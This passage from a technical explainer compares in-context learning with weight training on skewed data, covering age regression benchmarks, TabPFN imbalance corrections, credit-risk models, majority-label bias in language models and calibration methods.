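A model may also follow the prompt because it doesn't know the fact. Several of the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested could not name the author of any book in the dataset when asked directly, so they had no learned answer that conflicted with a false author named in the prompt. This lack of knowledge makes it easy for a prompt to correct a model about a rare fact, but also to mislead it.

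How often a fact changes may matter, as well as how often it appears in training data. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a passage changes a model's answer more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. This is a drawback for a wholesaler, whose prices change regularly and so most need updating from the prompt.

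### Worked examples and the frequency of their terms

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt usually don't include the answer to the query, so the frequency of the query's terms in the training data can still affect accuracy. For their main results, Kandpal and colleagues put four solved quiz questions in every prompt. These showed the model what kind of answer to give, but accuracy still depended heavily on how often the relevant fact had appeared in training.

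Arithmetic shows a similar pattern, although the rules of addition are the same for all numbers. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts, Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that few-shot accuracy on numerical problems was higher when the numbers were more common in the pretraining data. This could be partly because small and round numbers are both more common and easier to work with. The correlation still suggests the models were not applying a rule that works equally well for every number.

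Counting terms requires access to the training data, so this evidence comes mostly from open models that are smaller than the best current ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tests OLMo, an open model with published training data, and compares its accuracy after five worked examples with how often the two halves of a fact occur together in that data. Accuracy generally rose with frequency, but there were exceptions. OLMo matched stars to their constellations correctly 84 percent of the time, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the dataset.

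## Which does better on the same skewed dataset?

Most of these tests compare a language model with and without help from the prompt. A more direct test would give the same skewed dataset to two learners, one that trains its weights on the data and one that reads examples from the data in its prompt. *IM-Context* (Nejjar, Ahmed and Fink, 2024) comes closest to this. It uses regression tasks, where the answer is a number, such as a person's age, and some values are much rarer than others.

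### Guessing an age from similar faces

Two of their datasets, AgeDB and IMDB-WIKI, contain photographs of faces labelled with ages. AgeDB has about 12,200 training images and IMDB-WIKI about 191,500. The test sets are much more evenly spread across ages than the training sets. To see how rarity affects the error, researchers in this field count the training images in each one-year age bin. Bins with more than 100 images form the "many" region, those with 20 to 100 the "medium" region, and those with fewer than 20 the "few" region.

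The in-context method uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, to turn every photograph into a list of 768 numbers. For each test photograph, it finds the training photographs with the most similar lists. It puts these neighbours and their age labels into a prompt, followed by the test photograph, and a pretrained transformer predicts the missing age.

Nejjar and colleagues tried two such transformers, neither trained on faces. One uses GPT-2's design but was trained on artificial nonlinear functions instead of text. The other is a prior-data fitted network, a transformer pretrained on synthetic datasets to take a labelled dataset as its prompt and predict new cases. Both accept only about 20 numbers per example, so the researchers split each list into pieces and combined the resulting predictions.

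Neighbours of a rare face are often common faces, because there are more of them. The researchers therefore drew a second set from the same training data, with the proportions reversed. If 35-year-olds outnumber 90-year-olds a hundred to one in the original set, the ratio is one to a hundred in this "inverse-density" set. The GPT-2-style model received ten neighbours from each set.

The comparison models were standard ResNet-50 image networks, trained from scratch on the same photographs, with and without remedies for imbalance. The table gives the average error in years. The "best remedy" is the one with the lowest error in the "few" region. On AgeDB it is a combination of four techniques, and on IMDB-WIKI it is a single method, VIR.

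| Method | AgeDB, many | AgeDB, medium | AgeDB, few | IMDB-WIKI, many | IMDB-WIKI, medium | IMDB-WIKI, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, no remedy | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 | 7.23 | 15.12 | 26.33 |
| Trained network, best remedy | 6.32 | 7.45 | 9.21 | 6.56 | 11.81 | 20.96 |
| GPT-2-style model, in context | 5.67 | 6.71 | 7.83 | 7.35 | 11.15 | 17.71 |
| Prior-data fitted network, in context | 5.61 | 8.49 | 10.49 | 8.71 | 10.79 | 16.33 |

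On AgeDB, the GPT-2-style model beats the trained networks in every region. On IMDB-WIKI, both in-context models do better on rare ages, but the trained network does better in the many region and on the test set as a whole, where its error is 7.19 years against 7.76 for the better in-context model. Nejjar and colleagues attribute the trained network's advantage to the large number of training images of common ages.

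The paper's text gives the improvement in IMDB-WIKI's few region as 34.63 years, but its table gives 20.96 − 16.33 = 4.63, so the extra 3 is presumably a typo. The 1.02-year gain reported for the medium region is also measured against VIR. Another trained network had a lower error there, 11.50 years, and the gain over that network is 0.71 years.

The two in-context models differ in performance from each other as much as from the other methods. The prior-data fitted network is the best method on IMDB-WIKI's rare ages, but it does worse than three of the four remedies on AgeDB's rare ages. Someone with a new dataset would not know which in-context model to use.

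### Better everywhere, or better on rare ages?

A method could have a lower error on rare ages because it is less sensitive to rarity or because it is better at guessing ages in general. Dividing the error in the few region by the error in the many region helps to separate the two. On AgeDB, this ratio is 1.46 for the best trained rival and 1.38 for the GPT-2-style model, which learns in context. With the rival's ratio and its own error of 5.67 on common ages, the in-context model would have had an error of about 8.26 on rare ages. So of its 1.38-year gain on rare ages, about 0.95 years comes from being better at guessing ages in general and 0.43 from being less sensitive to rarity.

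The ratio falls much more on IMDB-WIKI, from 3.20 for the best of the trained models to 1.87 for the in-context model, a prior-data fitted network. But slightly more than half of this fall comes from the in-context model's larger error on common ages, which is not an advantage.

On text, the ratio instead shows the in-context model to be more sensitive to rarity, although it is more accurate in both regions. The task is to score the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, after 5,249 training pairs. The in-context model, which is GPT-2-style, has a mean squared error of 0.524 on common scores (the many region) and 0.566 on rare ones (the few region). The competing trained model that did best on rare scores has errors of 0.876 and 0.670, so it does better on rare scores than on common ones.

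### What the pretrained embeddings contribute

The text comparison also gives the in-context models a large advantage. They received embeddings from a modern sentence model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. That training is nearly the same as the task being tested. The competing models were recurrent networks that started from older vectors for single words. On the face datasets, too, only the in-context models benefited from CLIP.

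Nejjar and colleagues checked how much this mattered on AgeDB by training a small three-layer network on the same CLIP embeddings and fine-tuning the GPT-2-style model on the dataset.

| Learner on AgeDB | Many | Few | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch, no remedy | 6.62 | 13.67 | 2.06 |
| ResNet-50 from scratch, best remedy | 6.32 | 9.21 | 1.46 |
| Small network on CLIP embeddings | 5.97 | 9.01 | 1.51 |
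| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned | 5.73 | 8.09 | 1.41 |
| GPT-2-style model, in context | 5.67 | 7.83 | 1.38 |
| Prior-data fitted network, in context | 5.61 | 10.49 | 1.87 |

The small network has a lower error than the best ResNet-50 on rare ages. The in-context model's error there is 5.84 years lower than the plain ResNet-50's. The small network, which uses ordinary weight training, achieves 4.66 years of that reduction, or 80 percent. Most of the improvement over the plain ResNet-50 therefore comes from better embeddings.

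The in-context model still beats the small network by 1.18 years. Fine-tuning the in-context model's weights on AgeDB loses only 0.26 years of that advantage, so much of the advantage probably comes from what the transformer learned in pretraining. The prior-data fitted network used the same embeddings and also learned from its prompt, but it did worse than the small network on rare ages, so in-context learning alone evidently doesn't guarantee good results on them.

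### Why more neighbours help at first and then hurt

One might expect a longer prompt to be better, since it contains more information. To explain why it often isn't, Nejjar and colleagues assume that the transformer does at least as well as simply averaging the labels of its k neighbours. Let m be the expected label for the test input, m̄ the average expected label of the neighbours, and σ² the variance of the random noise in a label. The expected squared error is then at most

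(m − m̄)² + σ²/k + σ².

The first term is the squared bias, which is large if the neighbours are systematically older or younger than the person in the test photograph. The second is the variance, which shrinks as averaging cancels more of the noise. The last term does not depend on k.

Suppose that people who look equally old differ in age by about 6 years, so that σ² is 36. For a face that looks 35, there are plenty of neighbours on both sides, so their average stays close to 35. A face that looks 90 has few neighbours of its own age. Let the closest one also look 90, the next one 89, the one after that 88, and so on. These invented figures give the following errors, leaving out the constant σ²:

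| Neighbours | Bias term, age 90 | Variance term, both ages | Total, age 90 | Total, age 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 3.6 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 90.3 | 1.8 | 92.1 | 1.8 |

For the common age, each additional neighbour lowers the error slightly. For the rare age, the error falls until about five neighbours and then rises, because each new neighbour pulls the average further toward common ages. The researchers found the same U-shaped curve for rare targets when they computed the bound on AgeDB and the Boston house-price dataset, assuming that the system always finds the neighbours with the closest labels.

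Real retrieval is less reliable, because two faces can have similar embeddings and very different ages. When the researchers retrieved neighbours by their embeddings, plain averaging's error on rare targets rose quickly as the number of neighbours increased. The transformer did better than averaging, which supports their assumption.

At the extreme, the prompt contains the entire training set. Nejjar and colleagues argue that if attention imitates gradient descent on those examples, the model should then behave much like a network trained on the same skewed data, including its bias toward common values. They tested this with the prior-data fitted network on five tabular datasets. In every region, and especially for rare targets, the network predicted better from a small number of neighbours than from the whole training set.

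The exact number of neighbours matters less. When the researchers took 5 to 20 neighbours from each of the two sets, the GPT-2-style model's average error on rare targets across six tabular datasets stayed between 3.20 and 3.47.

### Tables of numbers, without CLIP

The tabular datasets give a fairer comparison, because both kinds of learner get the raw columns. They cover house prices, concrete strength, abalone age, crime rates, robot arm movement and aircraft wing design. On rare targets, the in-context model had an average error of 3.31, against 3.79 for a neural network and 4.05 for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. It had the lowest error on these targets in five of the six datasets.

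This average is less reliable than it looks, because the datasets use different units and those with large numbers dominate it. Nearly three quarters of the difference between the in-context model and the neural network comes from the concrete data. On house prices, the error on rare targets was 4.06 for the in-context model and 4.23 for the neural network, with standard deviations of about 1.6 and 1.5 over three runs.

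The in-context model also had the advantage of drawing its neighbours from the inverse-density set, while the trained methods used the original data and default settings. Results for the GPT-2-style model with neighbours from other sets show how much this helped. The last row gives the trained neural network for comparison.

| Source of the neighbours | Many | Medium | Few | Ratio of few to many |
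|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set only | 1.41 | 1.99 | 3.70 | 2.62 |
| Set with synthetic rare examples (SMOTER) | 1.68 | 2.09 | 3.37 | 2.01 |
| Original and inverse-density sets | 1.72 | 1.95 | 3.31 | 1.92 |
| Set with common examples removed | 2.42 | 2.38 | 3.17 | 1.31 |
| Inverse-density set only | 2.93 | 2.24 | 3.13 | 1.07 |
| None (trained neural network) | 1.44 | 2.13 | 3.79 | 2.63 |

When its neighbours come only from the original set, the in-context model performs almost the same as the trained network. Its error on rare targets is 0.09 lower, well within the variation between runs, and the two ratios are nearly the same. The remaining 0.39 of its advantage comes from re-balancing the examples. A network can also be trained on re-balanced data, but the comparison doesn't include one that was.

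Re-balancing raises the error on common targets here, as it does in weight training. Using only the inverse-density set nearly equalises the errors on common and rare targets, but mainly by doubling the error on common ones. Nejjar and colleagues combined the two sets because this gave the lowest overall error.

### Whose skew is it?

The two transformers learned from artificial data how to use a prompt, so they never trained on prompts in which middle-aged faces were common and old faces rare. Only the pool from which the system drew its examples was skewed. Huang and colleagues' theorem is about a model that learns from skewed data how to use its prompt, so *IM-Context* gives no direct evidence for or against the theorem's claim about training skew.

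Rare values are also easier to predict in regression than in the theorem's lookup task. Whether a model learns in context or in its weights, it can use examples of nearby ages to help predict a rare one. Faces aged 88 are useful for predicting the age of a face aged 90, for example, but knowing the price of a bolt doesn't help predict the price of a valve spring.

The comparison is still useful to someone who only wants good predictions from a small, skewed dataset, because it shows that a ready-made in-context model can match or beat a network trained on that dataset. The in-context model can also be quicker to set up. On IMDB-WIKI, computing the embeddings took 2 hours and 13 minutes, while training the ResNet-50 took 8 hours and 12 minutes. However, each in-context prediction took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the ResNet-50.

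### Stronger trained rivals

Trained networks have since nearly matched in-context learning on AgeDB. *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* (2025) looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and adjusts this search so that rare targets benefit as much as common ones. Combined with inverse square-root weighting, the method reached an error of 6.07 years overall and 7.93 on rare ages, compared with 6.05 and 7.83 for in-context learning. On IMDB-WIKI, the method's error in the many region was 6.29, lower than that of any method in *IM-Context*.

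Researchers have also found ways to train large pretrained models with the imbalance in mind. Du, Song and Li (2026), in *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to state a person's age. Ordinary fine-tuning made its answers drift toward the common ages. They therefore added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its answers. Their reward compares a whole batch of predicted ages with the true ones:

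2 Cov(q, y) / [Var(q) + Var(y) + (q̄ − ȳ)²],

where q stands for the predictions, y for the true ages, and q̄ and ȳ for their averages. A model that gives everyone the same common age gets a reward of zero, because its predictions don't vary with the true ages. On AgeDB and three other skewed datasets, this consistently improved on ordinary fine-tuning, especially in the medium and few regions. These models have billions of weights and extensive pretraining, so comparing them with the small GPT-2-style model would be no fairer than comparing it with the ResNet-50.

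Small differences on this benchmark mean little. Nejjar and colleagues took the results for competing methods from earlier publications, and such results can change when someone else repeats the experiment. For RankSim, a method that makes a network arrange its internal representations in order of age, they list an error of 9.68 years on rare ages. *More Data or Better Algorithms* (2025) lists 11.69 for the same method. That two-year difference is larger than the in-context model's lead over the best competing method.

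Errors on rare targets also vary more from one training run to the next. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, trained the same type of network ten times to estimate air pollution from sensor readings. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average error was within 1.5 percent of that average in the many region and within 12.5 percent in the few region. They also object that the limits of 20 and 100 examples come from classification and are arbitrary for continuous values. The few region can itself be skewed, in which case its average error mostly reflects its least rare values.

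They propose dividing the range of values into equally wide bins and averaging the bins' errors. For the pollution data, this average is 4.4 times the ordinary average error. Having a single score would also make it easier to judge a method that improves on rare ages but gets worse on common ones, as the in-context models do on IMDB-WIKI.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same task

The two kinds of learning can also be compared in language models. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim, 2026) tests models on finding events in a text and sorting them into types, some of which are rare. Its F1 scores combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of events it finds. Micro-F1 counts every event equally, so common types dominate it, while macro-F1 counts every type equally. The table gives results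 on MAVEN, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 168 event types.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no examples in the prompt | 36.1 | 24.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples in the prompt | 64.0 | 54.1 | 9.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 61.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned with sentence context | 68.1 | 62.1 | 6.1 |

Examples in the prompt help a lot, but fine-tuned models do better, even though they are smaller. The fine-tuned Llama model leads by about 4 points when common types dominate the score and 8 points when all types count equally. If in-context learning coped better with rare types, we would expect the lead to be smaller when all types count equally. However, the fine-tuned models learned from the full training set, while the prompted ones saw only a small part of it. On RAMS, a smaller collection of news articles, the gap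 was narrower, with a macro-F1 of 28.2 for the best prompted model and 30.9 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

How one trains the weights also matters. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, adapted CLIP to skewed image collections and found that fine-tuning all of its weights lowered accuracy on rare classes, even with a re-balanced loss. On ImageNet-LT, training only a new last layer gave 73.6 percent overall accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave 71.6 percent. Training between 0.1 and 2 percent of the weights worked better than training a larger share. A comparison that tests in-weights learning only with full fine-tuning may therefore make in-context learning look better than it should.

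Ben Baruch and colleagues made a closer comparison, testing the same image-and-text models on the same images before and after fine-tuning. Most of their prompts described the classes in words, without labelled examples. On food photographs, fine-tuning on skewed data lowered overall recall from 86.4 percent, averaged over all prompts, to 81.9 percent. On the other five datasets, fine-tuning raised overall recall by 2 to 10 points, although it could harm performance on rare classes.

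To measure that damage, they split each layer's calculation into the part due to the original weights and the part added by fine-tuning. Removing the added part raised recall on rare classes from 67.9 to 89.2 percent for food and from 34.3 to 77.7 percent for aircraft. For these classes, the model's earlier knowledge and a description in the prompt helped more than weights trained on a handful of images. But that earlier knowledge was also in the weights, so the result supports pretraining at least as much as prompting.

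*Data Presentation Over Architecture* (Tanna, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) compared in-context models with trained decision trees on two tabular loan datasets in which defaults are rare. On one dataset, the best in-context model gave a borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than one who repaid 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the decision trees. On the other, it narrowly lost, 71.3 to 71.8 percent. However, only the in-context models had examples balanced between defaults and repayments.

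## What happens when the examples in the prompt are skewed?

A prompt can be skewed even if the model's training data were not. Suppose the clerk pastes in records of 100 returned parts, 95 sound and 5 cracked, each with its gauge reading, and asks whether another part is cracked. The model will probably lean toward "sound". Whether that is a fault depends on where the new part came from.

### When a lean toward the common label is correct

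If the new part comes from the same stream of returns, the 95 and the 5 are evidence about it. As in the earlier inspection example, a correct predictor starts from odds of 5 to 95 and multiplies them by how many times better the gauge reading fits a cracked part than a sound one. With the bell curves from that example, centred on 0 for sound parts and 2 for cracked ones, it gives these probabilities of a crack:

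| Gauge reading | Prompt with 5% cracked parts | Prompt with 50% cracked parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 88% |
| 3 | 74% | 98% |

A reading of 2 is typical of a cracked part, but "sound" is still the better guess if only 5 percent of parts are cracked. Leaning toward "sound" becomes a mistake if the new part comes from somewhere else, such as a crate in which half the parts are cracked.

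In the lookup task of Huang and colleagues, nothing would justify such a lean, because the tokens that match the query settle the answer.

### Telling a lean from a failure to learn

A second predictor might learn nothing about gauges and give every part a 5 percent chance of being cracked. With the usual threshold of 50 percent, it would find no cracked parts, while the correct predictor finds 32 percent of them. Both results look poor, even though the correct predictor has learned to recognize cracks.

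Ranking the parts by their scores distinguishes the correct predictor from the one that learned nothing. The standard measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a random item from the rare class scores higher than a random item from the common class. The correct predictor has an AUC of 92 percent whether the prompt contains 5 or 50 percent cracked parts, because changing the mix multiplies all the odds by the same number, which doesn't change their order. The other predictor has an AUC of 50 percent.

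For the same reason, the AUC can't show whether a predictor favors one class too much. A better check is to use test cases with the same class mix as the prompt and compare the average probability the predictor gives the rare class with that class's actual share.

Ordinary accuracy measures both problems poorly. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) introduces an in-context model for tables. The model's accuracy trails its strongest competitor's by 1.3 percentage points on nearly balanced datasets, but by only 0.6 points when the common class is at least ten times as large as the rare one. At a ratio of ten to one, always giving the common label is already 91 percent accurate, which leaves little room for models to differ. The paper acknowledges that its accuracy figures do not show that the model recognizes rare classes better.

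### TabPFN with a rare class in the prompt

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) tested several corrections on TabPFN-2.5, a version of the best-known prior-data fitted network. The 11 datasets had two classes each and covered subjects such as spam, phishing websites and bank marketing. The prompts held 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, with 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent from the rare class. Every test set contained 500 cases of each class. The table gives averages over all these settings.

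| Correction | Average accuracy of the two classes | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Threshold set to the rare class's share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Downsampling the common class | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Oversampling the rare class | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Adding synthetic rare examples | 69.1% | 40.7% |

The threshold rule follows from weighing the two kinds of error. Let p be the predicted probability of the rare class, π₁ that class's share of the prompt and π₀ the common class's share. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, it pays to predict the rare class when Mp is greater than F(1 − p), or

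p > F / (F + M).

To give the classes equal importance, one makes each miss cost π₀/π₁ times as much as a false alarm. The threshold then becomes

π₁ / (π₁ + π₀) = π₁.

For the clerk's prompt this is 5 percent, which puts the cutoff at a gauge reading of 1, as logit adjustment did. The two rules are the same when there are two classes, and they work whether the probabilities come from trained weights or from a prompt.

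Downsampling discards common examples until the classes are equal in size, but TabPFN can predict well from little data, and a shorter prompt takes less compute to process. Both methods somewhat lower accuracy on the common class, downsampling more so. Nejjar and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in regression when they re-balanced the neighbours in the prompt.

Downsampling's small lead on the worse class comes entirely from one financial dataset, numerai28.6, which TabPFN could not predict at all. Downsampling raised accuracy on that dataset's worse class from 0.1 to 45.2 percent, but the average accuracy of the two classes stayed at 50 percent, no better than guessing. On the other ten datasets, the adjusted threshold did better on the worse class, with 77.9 percent accuracy against 76.5 for downsampling. A higher score on the worse class can therefore simply mean that a model divides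 its guesses more evenly.

### Was TabPFN wrong to lean?

McDowell and colleagues also compared the probabilities TabPFN predicted for the rare class with how often that class occurred. The predictions were accurate when the prompt was balanced and too low when it was skewed. They describe this as a bias toward the majority.

However, a correct predictor would also look biased in this test. Suppose 10 percent of the cases in a prompt are rare. A predicted probability of 10 percent then means that the query's details favour neither class. In a test set with equal numbers of each class, half of the cases with that prediction would belong to the rare class. The prediction would therefore look 40 points too low, although it is right for the mix in the prompt. A correct predictor would also score badly on the rare class in such a test, as the inspection example showed.

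The threshold that gives the highest average accuracy is more informative. If TabPFN favored the common class much more than it should, that threshold would be well below the rare class's share of the examples. In the case McDowell and colleagues show, a dataset of chess endgames with 500 examples per prompt, it was close to that share for every mix they tried. Most of TabPFN's tilt toward the common class therefore seems to be the correct response to the prompt.

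But ranking also got worse as the skew increased, and a new threshold can't fix that. In the chess data, when only 10 percent of the 25 examples in the prompt were rare (two or three examples), the AUC was well below its value for a balanced prompt, and the usual threshold missed about 80 percent of the rare class. Since the total stayed fixed, a more skewed prompt also had fewer rare examples to learn from, so the decline could be due to the ratio, the shortage of rare examples, or both.

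### Which remedies carry over to a prompt

Threshold adjustment and downsampling can be applied to in-context learning as well as to trained classifiers. Loss weighting, margin losses and retraining the last layer are available only to someone who trains or fine-tunes the model, because a model that answers from its prompt computes no loss and takes no gradient step.

Oversampling is possible in a prompt, but here it made the results much worse. To balance a prompt of 1,000 examples, 50 of them rare, each rare example must appear 19 times. McDowell and colleagues suggest that TabPFN fits the repeated points too closely and concentrates its predictions around them. TabPFN was trained on synthetic datasets where each row is a new observation, so it may treat 19 identical rows as strong evidence that the rare class occurs only there. The synthetic examples came from a generator that used the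 same data and the same family of models, and they added no new information.

Repeating examples doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LimiX-2, another pretrained in-context model for tables. On six tasks, repeating all 16 examples eight times, which kept the class proportions unchanged, raised accuracy from 60.3 to 64.8 percent. Using 128 different examples raised it much more, to 80.7 percent.

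A larger pool of real examples makes balancing more useful. The loan study by Tanna and colleagues compared seven ways to choose a prompt's examples, using five in-context models and prompts of about 1,000 to 50,000 loans. In the Home Credit data, about 8 percent of borrowers default, so a random prompt of 10,000 loans has about 800 defaulters. A balanced prompt of the same size has 5,000, nearly all of whom the random prompt would leave out. The average AUC was 70.3 percent with random examples, 73.4 percent with balanced ones, and 69.0 percent with synthetic examples made by SMOTE. On the Lending Club data, balancing raised the AUC only from 67.3 to 68.3 percent.

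This gain in ranking shows that the balanced prompts did more than change how strongly the model leaned toward one class. It also explains why balancing raised the AUC here, whereas downsampling in the TabPFN study could only remove examples.

Tanna and colleagues also report that, with random prompts on Home Credit, the models' yes-or-no predictions had almost no correlation with actual defaults. With balanced prompts of 50,000 loans, the correlation rose to between 0.19 and 0.26. They attribute the whole increase to the balanced prompt. But they left every model's decision threshold at its standard setting, and lowering it might have produced much of the same improvement.

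Bankruptcies are rarer still. *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting them, limits TabPFN's prompt to 10,000 companies, and a random sample of that size includes only tens of bankrupt ones. The benchmark therefore also includes tests with about three solvent companies for each bankrupt one in the prompt. The solvent companies are either chosen at random or sorted into clusters, with only the company nearest each cluster's centre kept.

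### When defaults become very rare

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) measures how well in-context and trained models rank borrowers when given the same skewed data. On six datasets, it lowers the share of defaulters in steps from 15 to 0.25 percent. The in-context models are TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. The trained models are CatBoost, which uses gradient boosting, and logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

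| Model | AUC at 15% defaults | AUC at 0.25% defaults | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, in context | 78.3% | 71.8% | 6.5 |
| TabICLv2, in context | 77.8% | 71.5% | 6.3 |
| CatBoost, trained | 77.0% | 68.3% | 8.7 |
| Logistic regression, trained | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |

The in-context models rank borrowers best both when defaults are most common and when they are rarest, and their lead over CatBoost grows as defaults become rarer. This is good evidence that in-context learning can cope better with a rare class than a strong trained method can. But logistic regression's performance drops the least. It is much worse to begin with and has fewer weights to fit, so a few defaulters are enough to bring it close to its best performance. A model's sensitivity to rarity therefore depends on more than whether it learns from a prompt.

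The same study tests whether the models lean too far toward the more common outcome, using 14 datasets with their natural default rates. TabPFN-3 underestimates the default rate on all 14, by 1.4 percentage points on average, and TabICLv2 on 13 of them, by 0.7 points on average. Logistic regression is almost exactly right on average, and CatBoost overestimates the rate by 1.3 points. Since the test data and the examples have the same share of defaults, a correct predictor would not consistently underestimate it. The error is small next to an average default rate of 22 percent, but it matters to a bank estimating its total losses. A correction fitted on past loans can remove it.

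### Language models and the majority label

Language models also tend to favor the label that appears most often in the prompt's examples, which researchers call majority-label bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from recency bias, a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and from a preference for words that were common in pretraining.

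*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, found that in-context learning had little majority-label bias and was less sensitive to label imbalance than fine-tuning. The researchers either put the same 16 examples in the prompt or used them to fine-tune the model. With GPT-J, the largest model they tested, going from nearly balanced to highly skewed examples lowered the average macro-F1 from 50.6 to 45.9 in context, and from 49.9 to 35.3 after fine-tuning.

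Splitting the results by type of task weakens that conclusion. On two-class tasks, GPT-J's in-context score went from 52.5 to 53.5, but random guessing would score about 50, so the score had little room to fall. On tasks with more classes, where the model did better than guessing, the score fell by 10.5 points in context and by 11.1 after fine-tuning.

A clearer test uses questions that a model can answer without examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions labelled "dog" or "cat", followed by a new description of a dog. With balanced labels, Qwen3-8B preferred "dog" to "cat" 86 percent of the time. This fell to 42 percent when seven of the eight examples were cats, and to zero when all eight were cats.

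The zero is defensible, since eight identical labels might mean that the task is always to answer "cat". The 42 percent is harder to justify. With seven cat examples to one dog example, answering "cat" makes sense only if the description fits a dog less than seven times as well as it fits a cat, and a description of something that barks and fetches sticks is clearly above that threshold.

Liu also looked at which answer each layer of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, favoured when all the examples were cats. The middle layers almost always favoured the right answer, "dog", but by layer 14 of 16 the model had switched to "cat" every time. The later layers therefore overrode information the model already had. The six main models all had 8 billion weights or fewer and were not trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model was much less affected by the skewed examples when Liu used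 its chat format, but this varied between model families.

The bias can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four worked examples that showed the model how to judge.

| Examples in the judge's prompt | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
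|---|---|---|
| 1 "yes", 3 "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 "yes", 1 "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judges | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Four examples are weak evidence of how many answers are acceptable. Someone with no prior opinion would estimate the share at two thirds after three "yes" examples and one "no", and at one third after the reverse. The judge's answers shifted more than this in one direction and not at all in the other. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tends to answer "yes", so extra "no" examples first have to offset that tendency. They used only one set of examples for each skewed ratio, and the mostly-"yes" set also had a different mix of question types, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. They recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several selections.

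A different in-context learner can make much better use of the same skewed examples. Mo and colleagues gave four language models 128 to 1,024 examples, in which 66 to 95 percent of the reasoning steps were correct, and asked them to judge whether new steps were correct. Accuracy averaged 59.9 percent across the two classes, correct and incorrect steps. The average rose to 74.4 percent when the language models only turned each example into a list of numbers and LimiX-2, another in-context learner, made the predictions from those lists.

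In one of these tasks, Qwen3.5-27B by itself caught 42 of 104 incorrect steps, while LimiX-2 caught 93 using the same examples. LimiX-2 accepted slightly fewer of the correct steps, but its overall accuracy was still higher, at 94.4 percent compared with 84.9 percent for Qwen. Most steps in the test were also correct, so some bias toward judging steps correct was justified, but Qwen's bias was strong enough to lower its accuracy even on that skewed test.

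### Skew within groups of people

A prompt can be balanced overall and still teach a model that a label is more common in one group than in another. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. As the share of positive examples in the prompt grew, the share of positive answers rose almost in proportion.

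The researchers then kept the number of examples fixed but made positive cases more common in one group than in the other. The models' predictions moved apart by up to 30 percentage points between light and dark skin, and by about 10 points between male and female patients in the X-rays. The gap may have been larger for skin tone because the models could recognise it from a photograph much more reliably than they could recognise sex from an X-ray. The test sets had the same disease rate in both groups, so the difference was an error there, though it could be a correct inference in a population where the rates differ.

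Balancing the examples within each group did not always even out the predictions across groups. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. With balanced examples, it predicted malignancy about 10 points more often for patients with dark skin. Gemini's gap was about 20 points without examples and shrank modestly with them. Xu and colleagues recommend matching the disease rates in the prompt to those in the population, overall and within each group, and checking the results for each group separately.

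### Correcting a language model's scores

A user with access to a language model's label probabilities can adjust them without changing the prompt. *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak* (Lin and You, 2024) compared three such corrections for Llama-2-13B on seven text classification tasks. The prompt contained one worked example, so it showed only one of the possible labels. The last column gives the average difference in accuracy between two classes.

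| Correction | Overall accuracy | Gap between classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 40.5 points |
| Batch calibration | 62.6% | 27.9 points |
| One fitted weight per class | 69.2% | 14.3 points |
| Adjustment that depends on the probability | 72.0% | 17.8 points |

Batch calibration uses a batch of unlabelled test cases to estimate how strongly the model favours each class, and then corrects for it. The other two methods need labelled examples to learn how to change each class's probability. A single weight per class works like logit adjustment, except that the weight is based on the model's observed errors instead of the class's frequency, so it can also correct preferences left over from pretraining.

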